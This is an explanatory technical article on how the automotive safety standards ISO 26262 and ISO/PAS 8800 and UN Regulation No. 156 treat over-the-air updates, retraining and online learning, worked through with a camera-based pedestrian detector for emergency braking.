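# Over-the-air updates and continual learning under ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800

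## The standards and what they count as a change

Carmakers can change a car's software after they have sold it by sending new code or data over a wireless link, which is called an over-the-air update. Many driver-assistance functions now depend on machine-learning models, whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to training data, and carmakers can send out new parameters the same way. Two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) bear most directly on the safety of such changes: ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics and software in road vehicles, and ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on artificial intelligence in vehicles.

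The example throughout is a car whose emergency braking relies on a camera and a neural network that detects pedestrians in the image. Reports from the road show that the network misses people on unlit streets. The carmaker's engineers add night images to the training data, train the network again at their own site (retraining) and send the new model version to every car already sold. A model version is one fixed set of trained parameters, with the code that runs it, released under one identifier. Even if the code is unchanged, the detector may behave differently, by day as well as by night.

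ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems, whether from a random chip failure or a design mistake. *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, the part on supporting processes, expressly excludes the "nominal performance" of these systems. A memory error that corrupts a pedestrian detector's output therefore falls under ISO 26262. If the detector's network runs exactly as built but misses a man in a dark coat, the hazard falls under ISO 21448, which covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), meaning hazards from insufficient performance where nothing has broken.

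ISO/PAS 8800, whose full title is *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), tailors or extends clauses of ISO 26262 to address malfunctions of an AI system and extends ISO 21448 to address insufficiencies. Under ISO/PAS 8800, what the detector does on the unlit street is an output insufficiency, meaning an unsafe or inadequate output that can occur even though nothing has broken. The specification also covers some systems that ISO 21448 does not, such as an engine controller that uses AI to tune its performance. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) stresses that ISO/PAS 8800 complements the two older standards rather than replacing them.

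ISO/PAS 8800 offers principles from which each project builds its own argument, because the field moves too fast and uses of AI vary too much for detailed requirements on process or product. It leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle-level standards. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that this assumes someone has already turned the tolerable risk of the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. According to that paper, nobody has finished this work for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself under some conditions and a person takes over on request. For the pedestrian detector, the tolerable rate of missed pedestrians has to come from somewhere else before anyone can judge whether the new model version meets it.

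A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. For the detector, it would link a claim about braking for pedestrians to test results, analyses and assumptions about where people drive the car. ISO/PAS 8800 calls the part about the AI system an assurance argument. Type approval, used in Europe, Japan and elsewhere, is an authority's certification of a vehicle type before sale. The maker may then build any number of cars that match the approved type, but a later software change may mean they no longer match. UN Regulation No. 156 governs software updates under type approval. It requires the maker to run a managed process for updates and determine whether each one affects an approval.

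ISO standards are voluntary, but a carmaker may follow ISO 26262 because customers demand it or because a court may ask about the state of the art. UN regulations are legally binding in the countries that apply them.

### Four kinds of change

"Software update" is too coarse a term for judging what an update puts at risk. The detector could change in four ways.

| Change | Example in the detector | What stays fixed | Who can test it before it reaches the road |
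|---|---|---|---|
| New code | A new routine prepares camera images for the network | The network's parameters and the hardware | The maker, its suppliers and outside assessors, on the exact program |
| New calibration data | A lower confidence threshold for braking | Code and trained parameters | The same people, who can also step one known value through its range |
| A retrained model | New parameters after training on night images | Usually the code and the network's structure | The maker, on the exact model version but only a sample of possible scenes; outsiders, if they get the model or a car |
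| Parameters that change in use | Each car adjusts its own network as it drives | The learning procedure and its limits | Nobody, for the parameters that will later be running; the maker can test only the procedure and its limits |

Real updates mix these. A retrained network often comes with a new braking threshold, because the old threshold suited the old network's confidence scores.

Online learning, unlike retraining, changes a model's parameters while it is in use. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, point out that the data a network receives while running also shape its behaviour. The memory cells of a recurrent network, for instance, depend on what the network has just processed. This is not learning in the sense of the table, because the trained parameters are the same at the end of the drive as at the start. A tester can replay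 the same sequence of images and expect the same output. With online learning, the tester would also need the parameters that the car had at that moment.

### How ISO 26262 handles a change

ISO sells the full standards and publishes their contents lists and some introductory text for free. The clause numbers below are from the second edition of ISO 26262, published in December 2018. Older commentary often cites the 2011 first edition, which numbers some clauses differently. In Part 2, the safety case moved from 6.4.6 to 6.4.8, and the functional safety assessment from 6.4.9 to 6.4.12.

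A change begins with a request. Clause 8 of Part 8, on change management, covers planning in 8.4.1 and change requests in 8.4.2. For the detector, a useful request would identify the deployed model version, the missed pedestrians that prompted the change and the proposed retraining.

The next step is to analyse the request (8.4.3), mainly through an impact analysis. Synopsys' *Change Management with Impact Analysis During Safety-Critical IP and SoC Development*, a chip-design vendor's account of the standard, describes this as a systematic evaluation of changes to a system. When engineers modify or reuse an existing element, they check whether it still meets its safety requirements in the context where it will operate. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 2* (2018) treats the item (6.4.3) separately from reuse of an existing element (6.4.4). The item is the system that delivers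 a function to the vehicle, here emergency braking, and the existing element is the detector. If the night update only retrains the detector, the hazard is unchanged, since the car may still fail to brake for a person. The required level of rigour, which ISO 26262 grades in four automotive safety integrity levels from A to D (the strictest), should therefore stay the same. If the update also switches on emergency braking in conditions where it used to be off, the item has changed, and the engineers have to reassess the hazards.

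The boundary of an item has become harder to define. HORIBA MIRA's *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2024), a set of slides from a British engineering consultancy, notes that ISO 26262 was written with self-contained systems such as braking or steering in mind. Newer cars run many functions on a few central computers. If one network detects pedestrians for emergency braking, headlamp control and parking, retraining it changes three items, and an impact analysis that covers only emergency braking misses the other two.

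The next step is to decide on the request (8.4.4) and choose which safety activities to repeat. ISO 26262 calls this choice tailoring (Part 2, 6.4.5). Under the general rules in Part 8, whoever claims compliance must meet every requirement, unless tailoring shows that it does not apply or an assessed rationale shows that the departure is acceptable. A team that wants to skip the daytime tests after retraining on night images must therefore argue for skipping them. What the team knows about the new network determines how strong that argument can be and how much old test evidence may support it.

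The engineers then implement and document the change (8.4.5), while configuration management (clause 7) records which version of each item belongs to which release. For ordinary software, the items are source code, build tools and documents. For the detector, they must include the training images, their labels, the training program with its settings, and the resulting parameters. Without these, the maker could store the new model version but not explain how it was produced.

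Last, the maker updates the safety case (Part 2, 6.4.8), has it reviewed, audited and assessed (6.4.9 to 6.4.12) and releases the product (6.4.13). Subclause 6.4.13 is headed "Release for production", but an over-the-air update goes to cars that left the factory long ago. Clause 7 of Part 2 covers safety management after that release, through operation and service. A maker who sends out new model versions every few months therefore has to follow clauses 6 and 7 at the same time.

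### Where a retrained model fits

This sequence allows a maker to enter a retrained network as a change, but the team may have difficulty deciding which technical rules to apply to it. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) notes that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks.

One option is to count the network as a software unit, the smallest piece of software that the standard has engineers verify by itself. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a review based on the first edition, worked through this assumption and found that some of the rules cannot apply. Two examples are inspection of the implementation and structural code coverage, which measures how much of the program the tests have exercised. Coverage fails because a typical network carries out the same multiplications for every image, so a single photograph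 can exercise nearly all the code. The old and new detectors would get the same score, however well or badly each one detects pedestrians at night.

The other option is to count the learned parameters, or weights, as calibration data. Weights seem to fit this term, which ISO 26262 uses for values that engineers apply after they have built the software, such as an engine's idle speed, because they are also numbers that a fixed program reads. Part 6, on software development, covers configurable software, and the contents list of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018) includes an Annex C on software configuration that is normative, meaning it contains requirements and not just advice.

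Some of what engineers do with calibration data also works for weights. They can give a set of weights an identifier, check that it matches the code that will read it, and protect it in memory with checksums. But a single weight in the detector has no unit, purpose or sensible range, as an idle speed does. An engineer who raises the idle speed by fifty revolutions per minute can say what will happen, whereas there may be millions of weights, and they act only in combination. A range check on weights is useful for finding corrupted data, but it is no evidence that the detector works, because every weight could lie within the range seen in the old version while the new version fails to detect children.

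Ullrich and colleagues argue more strongly that fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing network for a particular task, makes all earlier proofs and validations of the network obsolete, because it modifies the weights and so respecifies the system's behaviour. They infer this from how training works and do not measure how much behaviour changes in a typical update. The argument applies only to the network, so tests of the brake actuator or the camera housing remain valid after retraining. It is still a sound reason not to treat weights like a setting such as idle speed.

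ISO/PAS 8800 offers a third classification. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains, in a case study on estimating battery charge, that an AI model in the specification's sense can be a trained network together with its weights and hyper-parameters (the settings of the network and its training). Under that definition, changing the weights changes the AI model, even if the code stays the same. The paper first identifies where ISO 26262 still applies as written and where a project needs the tailored version.

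Annex C of ISO/PAS 8800, "ISO 26262 gap analysis for ML", covers the tailoring. The annex is informative, so it gives guidance but sets no requirements. In ISO's August 2024 draft, it has headings for Part 4, on system development, which gets about a page, and Part 6, on software, which gets about six. It has no heading for Part 8, although the draft's introduction lists Part 8 among the parts that the specification tailors or extends. The most likely reading is that change requests, impact analysis and configuration management apply to a retrained network much as they do to anything else, and that the committee saw the main problem in software development and verification. Retraining has its own subclause in clause 14, on measures during operation. A separate Annex F deals with identifying software units inside systems that use neural networks, which suggests that the question raised in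 2018 was still open.

Published proposals for filling the gap mostly shift attention from the program to the data. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes a general shift under ISO/PAS 8800 from implementation to data and tooling. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) had already argued for bringing dataset development into the standard's V-model, which pairs each design stage with a test stage. The end product it describes is a frozen model, weights included. Retraining is compatible with this if each model version is a new frozen product, but online learning is not. Emil Gracić and Gregor Pawelke of CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, recommend adding three lifecycle phases (prepare data, train model, deploy model) to close gaps they see in both ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800.

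The most defensible treatment of the night update combines parts of both older categories. The maker can store, identify and protect the weights as it does calibration data, but should verify the detector's behaviour as it would a newly designed function. Classifying the weights as calibration data to justify lighter testing would misuse the category.

### The third edition of ISO 26262

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still in force. ISO confirmed Part 6 in 2024, and a full revision is well advanced. DIN, the German standards body, dates the start of the Part 2 project to October 2024. Comments on a second working draft of Part 1, the vocabulary, closed in March 2026. National standards bodies have from 14 October 2026 until early January 2027 to vote on the drafts of Part 8, which contains the rules on change management, and Part 10, the guidelines. HORIBA MIRA expected publication of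 the revision in the fourth quarter of 2027, subject to change.

The fullest public forecast of the new edition's content is UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), a January blog post by the testing and certification company. UL expected the edition to tailor Part 6 to machine learning, give guidelines for handling training data, align with ISO/PAS 8800 and extend Annex C to cover the "configuration of machine learning". If the committee has kept to that plan, learned weights will get their own rules alongside those for calibration data, which would settle much of the argument above. However, UL wrote when preparatory work had only just begun, and the post mentions over-the-air updates only in passing, among the sources of new risk from security failures.

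The catalogue entry for the draft of Part 8 repeats the scope of the 2018 edition, including the exclusion of nominal performance. This is weak evidence about the draft itself, because catalogue entries can carry old wording forward. If the wording stands, the new edition would exempt systems released or under development before its publication, including those in cars already on the road. For later alterations to released systems, it would tailor the safety lifecycle to the alteration. If a maker sold a detector in 2026 and retrained it in 2028, the retraining would be such an alteration, and the maker would again have to decide, and justify, how much of the work to repeat.

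## Monitoring, retraining and online learning under ISO/PAS 8800

Before a carmaker can retrain the pedestrian detector for unlit streets, its engineers have to find out that the detector misses people there. Clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800, "Measures during operation", covers the process from planning how to monitor cars in use to releasing a new model version. The clause is about nine pages long in ISO's published edition, and roughly one of those pages is about retraining. The inputs and outputs in the table are reconstructed from the clause's headings and published accounts of the specification, so ISO's own list of required documents may differ.

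| Subclause | Takes in | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| 14.4 Planning for operation | Known weaknesses of the released detector; assumptions behind its safety case | A plan for what to watch, who watches it and what triggers a response |
| 14.5 Periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument | The current argument and new evidence from the road | A confirmed argument, or a list of claims that no longer hold |
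| 14.6 Measures to assure safety during operation | Risks that remain after development | Monitors and fallbacks in the car; guidance for drivers |
| 14.7 Field data collection | Sensor recordings, driver actions, complaints, crash reports | Confirmed cases, with the conditions in which they occurred |
| 14.8.1 Field risk evaluation | Those cases and the distance driven | A judgement on whether the risk is acceptable |
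| 14.8.2 Countermeasures | An unacceptable risk | Interim protection and a decision on a lasting repair |
| 14.8.3 Re-training, re-validation, re-approval, re-deployment | New data and revised requirements | A new model version in the cars and an updated argument |

### Watching the cars in use

Planning starts from the weaknesses that the developers already know about. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for BSI, the British standards body, applies the specification to a traffic-sign detector. A project has to produce a list of the AI system's known insufficiencies, with the part of the input space where each occurs. For the pedestrian detector, an entry might read "people in dark clothing away from street lamps; few training images". The plan can then specify which recordings the cars should keep from such streets and how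 many confirmed misses call for action.

The assurance argument is re-evaluated periodically, even if nobody has reported a problem. It rests on assumptions about conditions on the road, which can go out of date while the network stays the same. Engineers call a difference between a model's training data and the data it meets in use a distributional shift. Suppose the detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 5% by night, and the developers assumed that one pedestrian in ten would appear at night. The overall miss rate is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%. If the cars sell well in northern countries and the night share rises to three in ten, the rate becomes 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 5% = 2.2%, although no parameter has changed. A shift can also raise the miss rate at night, for instance if more pedestrians start wearing black winter coats.

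Annex G of ISO's August 2024 draft has separate headings for distributional shift and for out-of-distribution data, meaning inputs unlike those in the training set. Both matter for monitoring because training data cover only the conditions in which they were collected. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* concludes that monitoring in service must keep verifying the assumptions made in training. According to Ullrich and colleagues, researchers do not yet know how particular kinds of shift affect safety, so a measured shift is a reason to investigate but does not show how much danger there is.

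ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether they are safe and whether the developers know about them, as *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) explains. The unlit street starts out unsafe and unknown, and field data have to make it known. This is difficult because the detector's output is the same for a street with an undetected pedestrian as for an empty one. Other evidence has to reveal the miss. A driver may brake hard while the detector reports nothing, or the radar may pick up an echo where the camera network finds no object. The network may also first detect a person at ten metres, which suggests that it missed the same person at thirty. A cluster of such late detections after dark would be a useful first sign of the night problem, since it requires neither an accident nor a complaint. All these signals undercount misses, however, because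 the car may record nothing unusual if a pedestrian steps back to the kerb and the driver never notices.

Some field monitoring happens on the carmaker's servers, where a program may select recordings for people to review. The published scope of ISO/PAS 8800 states that such monitoring outside the vehicle can affect safety indirectly. It excludes the development of these outside elements, though developers can use the specification as a reference where no other guidance exists. This exclusion matters because a selection program that discards dark images as poor quality would remove the cases the engineers need.

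An out-of-distribution detector in the car can help find suspicious cases by comparing incoming data with the training data and flagging what looks unfamiliar. Ullrich and colleagues describe this as a continuous check on assumptions implicit in the training data. If most training images came from lit streets, the detector could flag unlit ones as a group. But the network may handle an unfamiliar scene without trouble, and it can miss a man in a dark coat in a scene that looks ordinary. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) points out that such detectors also depend on the model and dataset. After retraining the network, engineers would therefore have to check the detector again too.

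Yang and Wang tested another method, a small monitoring program that checks a network's output against a fixed rule. Any object that the network classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead had to keep a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In a driving simulator, they ran a pedestrian detector through 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden people. In the difficult scenarios, the detector failed the safety requirement 31 times without any internal sign of trouble, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one of them, glare made the network lose a pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor raised an alarm because a tracked person had vanished at close range. It raised no false alarms in the 100 ordinary scenarios, but with so few tests, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate extends to 3.6%, which would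 be far too high if each alarm applied the brakes.

In the two failures that the monitor missed, the network confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a further rule that no true pedestrian may be labelled "statue". A simulator can check this rule because it stores the true identity of every object, but a car on the road has no such record. A rule about objects classified as pedestrians also cannot catch a person whom the network never detects. The monitor still collects useful data for retraining, since it logs the input, the output and the broken rule for each violation.

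### From field risk to a new release

Field risk evaluation converts confirmed cases into a rate and compares it with the tolerable rate. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* gives an example criterion of at most one undesired event per million kilometres. Suppose the carmaker applied this to dangerous misses and confirmed six of them in two million kilometres on unlit roads. The observed rate would be three times the limit, and the true rate would probably be higher. If the same six cases were divided by 20 million kilometres of day and night driving, the rate would be less than a third of the limit. The evaluation therefore depends on counting kilometres driven in the relevant conditions.

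Ullrich and colleagues would respond to a failed assumption either by narrowing the system's use until the assumption holds again or by changing the method to cope with the new conditions. Narrowing is quicker. If the detector served a hands-free driving function, the carmaker could disable that function on unlit roads while engineers retrain the network. Switching off emergency braking at night would be a poor interim measure, because it would remove protection from the pedestrians whom the detector does find. Lowering the confidence threshold for braking after dark and warning drivers would keep that protection, but it would also increase false braking, which Hawkins notes can cause rear-end collisions. The carmaker would also have to test the new threshold before sending it out, though this should take less time than retraining.

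Retraining then begins with the datasets. According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 requires the dataset lifecycle to account for insufficiencies observed after deployment, and each dataset requirement must trace back to an AI safety requirement. For the night update, the engineers might specify a minimum number of images for each combination of lighting, distance and clothing. Hawkins' example uses three separate sets: development data, internal test data (a fifth of the images in each class) and verification data, which people outside the development team create. Each set would need different new night images. If the team trained on every field recording, it would have none left to show that the new version can detect people it has not been trained on.

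Re-validation has to cover daytime too, since retraining may have changed how the detector behaves in daylight. Engineers test the detector alone, then the integrated AI system, and then validate that system within the larger vehicle system. Hawkins' traffic-sign example also shows how to find a safety margin. Engineers added haze to test images in steps until the detector fell below its required mean average precision of 0.9, a combined score for finding, classifying and locating objects. The selected network met the requirement up to a haze level of 0.5. Reducing the light in test images in the same way would show how dark a street can become before the new pedestrian detector fails.

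*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework* reports that ISO/PAS 8800 requires any modified AI system to be re-approved before it returns to operation. The paper does not say who must approve it. Since the specification is voluntary, the carmaker's own release authority presumably decides, after the assessments that ISO 26262 calls for. A type-approval authority is involved in the decision only if the update affects a type approval.

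After re-deployment, monitoring starts again with the new version. Under the example criterion, the fleet would have to drive about three million kilometres on unlit roads without a dangerous miss to support, with 95% confidence, a rate below one per million kilometres. This calculation assumes that monitoring would detect every dangerous miss.

Annex G covers architectural and development measures. In the August 2024 draft, section G.5 has two parts, "Dynamic environment monitoring" and "AI model modification". This grouping fits a process in which changes on the road prompt changes to the model, but the second heading could refer to work at the developer's site, learning in the car or both. The annex is informative, so it does not add to or relax the requirements of clause 14.

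### Online learning

The published scope, introduction and contents list of ISO/PAS 8800 neither exclude online learning nor permit it. The introduction states that the specification is not restricted to specific AI methods, which leaves room for online learning. The phrase "continuous development" in the heading of 14.8 does not necessarily mean online learning, since a team can develop a model continuously and still release only frozen versions.

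*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework* reports mandatory re-approval, whereas Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, list "continuous learning and adaptation based on real-world data" as part of the ISO/PAS 8800 lifecycle. The two accounts are compatible if the learning happens at the developer's site and every new version goes through approval. They conflict only if Chen and colleagues mean that cars may learn while driving, which the list does not specify. Elsewhere they treat learning in operation as an open problem, and criticise AMLAS, a method for building safety cases for machine-learning components, for not fully addressing it. The report of mandatory re-approval is the better guide because it states a specific duty and when it applies.

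That duty supports a short argument against online learning:

1. Approval applies to a model version that someone has tested.
2. Online learning creates model versions that nobody has tested.
3. A car that learns online therefore drives with an unapproved model version.

The second premise is hard to deny for a neural network whose weights change on the road, but the first is easier to challenge. A carmaker could seek approval for the whole AI system, including the learning procedure and its limits, and argue that learning within those limits does not modify what the assessors approved. The assessors would still need evidence about every version the procedure could produce.

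Bounded adaptation limits what a car can change after sale to a range the maker can test beforehand. Suppose each car may adjust only its braking threshold, between 0.5 and 0.7, to suit its own camera. The maker can test that range in small steps before sale, which for practical purposes covers every setting the car could reach. This approach does not scale to a detector's millions of weights, because the number of combinations grows too quickly. With ten settings per value, three adjustable values give 1,000 combinations and twenty give 10²⁰.

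Others would let the learner run untested versions and rely on a fixed safety monitor to override it. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* examines this design for a network that estimates battery charge. A simple monitor reads voltage and temperature and can block the network's estimate to prevent the battery from overheating uncontrollably. The paper adds that the network itself must still meet some of the safety requirements if it can fail in any way that the monitor cannot stop.

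Two physical measurements give a fairly direct warning of the worst outcome for the battery, but no comparable measurement shows that the camera network has missed a pedestrian. A monitor can veto braking for a person who is not there, but it can correct a miss only if it has its own evidence that someone is in the road. Radar can supply some of this evidence, but if the monitor could find pedestrians reliably by itself, there would be little reason to let the camera network learn on the road. Online learning could also introduce failures that did not exist when the engineers tuned the monitor. Yang and Wang's monitor missed two failures even though the network it was checking did not change.

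A third option is shadow mode, in which a learning copy of the detector runs beside the approved one but does not control the brakes, so no untested version ever acts. To use what the copy has learned, the maker must collect the new parameters, test them and release them. This amounts to retraining under 14.8.3 with part of the computation done in the car. The copy also needs a reliable source of correct answers. If it learns from the approved detector's output, it will treat each missed pedestrian as empty road and learn to repeat the mistake.

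The argument against online learning therefore holds for the pedestrian detector's weights. It is weaker for a function with a few tightly bounded values, or one where a simple monitor can catch every dangerous failure.

It also matters whether one car learns or the whole fleet does. This distinction came up briefly at GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, when it considered Russia's *Artificial intelligence definition and specifics of its application for automated road vehicles* (2021). Russia's expert proposed treating AI as software, with no design requirements specific to AI. The expert from CLEPA, which represents European car-parts suppliers, replied that regulators should address continuous learning at the level of the vehicle identification number, meaning in an individual car. GRVA ran out of time to discuss the distinction.

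If the maker combines what many cars have learned into one model version, it can test that version before sending it to the fleet. If each car instead keeps its own changes, a million cars may soon run a million different versions, and a good record in one car is then little evidence of how another will perform.

### The revision of ISO/PAS 8800

ISO issues a publicly available specification (PAS) quickly to meet a market need. As *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* explains, ISO must turn it into a standard within six years or withdraw it. For ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, that period ends in December 2030.

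ISO marked the specification for revision on 10 February 2026. It abandoned two preliminary projects that would have replaced the specification with a two-part PAS, closing the second, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, on 16 March. ISO had already received new proposals, dated 3 March, for two parts without the PAS label, so the committee seems to have continued the revision but changed the type of document. On 7 October 2026 it registered both parts as projects for full International Standards: ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements.

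Part 2 will define the AI safety lifecycle and requirements that apply to any AI technology. Later parts can refine these for specific methods such as machine learning, so general duties for field monitoring may appear well before detailed rules for retraining a neural network. Neither part's published scope mentions online learning. In June 2026, the same working group began two companion technical reports, DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. The second could help carmakers compare old and new versions of a model. Until the new standards appear, the 2024 specification remains the current edition.

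## Approving an over-the-air update under UN rules

After re-approving the retrained pedestrian detector, as clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800 requires, the carmaker still has to establish that cars running the new version match their type approval. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, sets out how to do this. The paragraph numbers below are from the regulation's original text.

The regulation defines software as digital data and instructions, and it counts a change of configuration parameters as an update. A file of new weights is therefore an update, even if the code stays the same and engineers class the weights as calibration data. The regulation does not specify how well a detector must find pedestrians. Each system's own regulation sets its performance requirements, and here that is UN Regulation No. 152 on emergency braking in cars.

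### The audited update system

A vehicle maker needs a certificate for its software update management system, its organisation and procedures for delivering updates. To get it, the maker describes the system, signs a declaration and demonstrates its processes to an approval authority or a technical service, a testing body that works for the authority. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from the British approval authority, VCA, describes the approach as audit-based and includes interviews among the methods. The certificate lasts up to three years, and the authority can check compliance at any time and withdraw the certificate. If it expires, existing vehicle approvals remain valid.

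The maker must be able to identify every software version, find other systems that depend on the updated one, and confirm that the update is compatible with the last known hardware and software of each target car. For the night update, this check should exclude cars whose older cameras produce images unlike those in the new training data.

For each update, the maker must record its purpose, the systems it may affect, which of these are type-approved, and whether the update affects their approval. The maker must also record whether it sought approval and confirm that the update passed verification and validation. VCA names ISO 24089, *Road vehicles — Software update engineering*, as the closest applicable standard. A maker can cite it as evidence of sound processes, but still needs the certificate.

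The RXSWIN links the software relevant to a UN regulation to its type approval, with the X standing for the regulation's number. For each RXSWIN, the maker keeps an auditable register of the relevant software versions, with checksums or similar data that reveal alterations. An inspector can read the RXSWIN through the car's diagnostic port. The maker has to change it only when a modification leads to an extended or new approval, so two cars with the same RXSWIN may run different versions of the detector. A crash investigator would need to know the software version too.

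The original version of UN Regulation No. 156 let makers declare software versions to the authority instead of storing RXSWINs in the car. An amended version, the 01 series, became binding on 4 June 2026 (United Nations, *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156*, 2026). According to an interpretation paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, updates to registered cars now require an RXSWIN for every type approval that the maker assesses during the update, except where the maker plans no software updates for the system a regulation covers.

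Over-the-air installation has its own conditions. If an update fails or stops halfway, the car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state, and it must have enough power to do so before installation begins. If installing an update while driving may be unsafe, the maker must show how it will prevent the car from being driven during installation. An update that requires skilled work, such as recalibrating a sensor, can proceed only when a skilled person is present or in control. Users must be able to find out beforehand what the update is for, what it changes, how long it will take and which functions will be unavailable, and afterwards whether it succeeded.

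These recovery rules cover failed installations. If the new detector installs correctly but misses more children in daylight, the rules do not require the car to go back to the old version. The maker would have to find the problem through field monitoring and send another update.

### Which approval the detector needs

Before release, the manufacturer must assess whether the update affects any approved system, or adds or alters functions compared with the approved vehicle (7.1.1.8 and 7.1.1.9). It must consider whether the approval documents need changing and whether the earlier test results still cover the vehicle. This assessment resembles the impact analysis in ISO 26262, but it compares the updated vehicle with the approved type.

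Suppose the approval file describes the camera and the speeds at which emergency braking works, and contains results from daytime track tests with a pedestrian dummy. The night update could then have one of three outcomes.

| What the update does | Approval needed | What the maker does |
|---|---|---|
| Improves detection on unlit streets; the file and the track results still describe the car | None | Records its assessment and releases the version under the same RXSWIN |
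| Changes when the car brakes, so the authority needs new track tests | Extension of the existing approval | Applies, waits for the extension and releases the version under a new RXSWIN |
| Adds a system that performs the whole driving task | New approval for that system | Applies under the regulation for automated driving before enabling the function |

EU law is more specific about the second row. Under *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), a change to the recorded particulars is an extension if it requires further inspections or tests, if information on the approval certificate has changed, or if new legal requirements have begun to apply. Any other change to the particulars, such as a corrected description in the file, needs only revised pages. An extension is not enough if the update changes a feature that the system regulations use to define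 the vehicle type.

The manufacturer first judges whether an update needs approval. If it decides that the night update does not, the authority may not see the reasoning until a later audit.

An extension may also leave a legal gap for cars already on the road, because type approval covers only a design, and each registered car falls under national registration law. In a presentation for the carmaker Stellantis, Zastrow (2021) listed harmonising national laws on approval-relevant updates to registered cars as an open point. Some of this uncertainty remains, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Questions concerning RxSWIN procedures* records that Japan has asked whether makers can perform such updates under regulations that do not refer to the UN's common RXSWIN provisions.

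### Why "no change" is harder to show after retraining

Suppose a carmaker fixes a line of code that converts speed wrongly when the driver sets the display to miles. Engineers can trace every calculation that uses the converted value and show that the rest of the program is unchanged. If emergency braking does not use the value, its earlier track tests still apply.

Retraining offers no such boundary, because it can change weights that contribute to the result for every image. The engineers have to compare the behaviour of the two versions instead, and equal scores do not prove equal behaviour. If both versions miss 100 pedestrians in the same 10,000 daytime images, but only 60 of the misses are the same, the new version finds 40 people the old one missed and misses 40 the old one found. The overall miss rate is 1% for both, but some pedestrians are now at greater risk.

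Repeating the approval test adds little evidence. If the car stops for the dummy in all ten runs, the true failure rate under those conditions could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Supporting a rate below 1% would take about 300 runs without a failure, and those runs would still cover only one kind of scene.

Regulation No. 156 can be read in two ways. If fine-tuning makes earlier validation obsolete, as Ullrich and colleagues argue, the old test results never cover a retrained network, and every retraining would need the authority's attention. On a looser reading, the old results still cover the car if it would pass the same tests again. The regulation also refers to changes in the "parameters" used to define or approve a system. These are characteristics set out in legislation, such as a speed range, but a machine-learning engineer could mistake them for network weights.

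The looser reading is more workable, and it fits a system in which makers assess their own updates. But it makes "no effect on the approval" a much weaker statement than "no change in behaviour". A maker could truthfully record no effect on the approval for an update that made a detector worse at finding people in wheelchairs, if the approval tests never included a wheelchair user.

### What the new automated driving rules add

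In June 2026, WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle regulations, adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems (ADS), which perform the whole driving task while active. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval under a 1958 agreement. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 is its counterpart under a 1998 agreement that also includes countries without type approval, such as the United States. The rules don't apply to a car with emergency braking alone, but they would matter if the pedestrian detector became part of an ADS.

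Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) received the draft from the agreement's administrative committee on 28 July 2026 and dated its notice to member countries 30 July. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months of the notification, a period that ends in late January 2027. It would then enter into force at once, except in countries that had objected or given notice that they would not yet apply it. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the regulation was expected to enter into force in roughly one month, which does not fit this procedure.

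The rules require makers to have an audited safety management system covering the whole life of the ADS and to show that their test methods, including simulations, are credible. Makers must also submit a safety case showing that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. After approval, they must monitor the cars and report critical and significant occurrences. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told WP.29 in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

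A safety case makes it harder to treat a retrained detector as irrelevant to the approval. With a track test, the maker can check whether the car would still pass, but with a safety case it has to check whether every claim that relied on the old detector still holds, including claims about unlit streets and people in unusual clothing.

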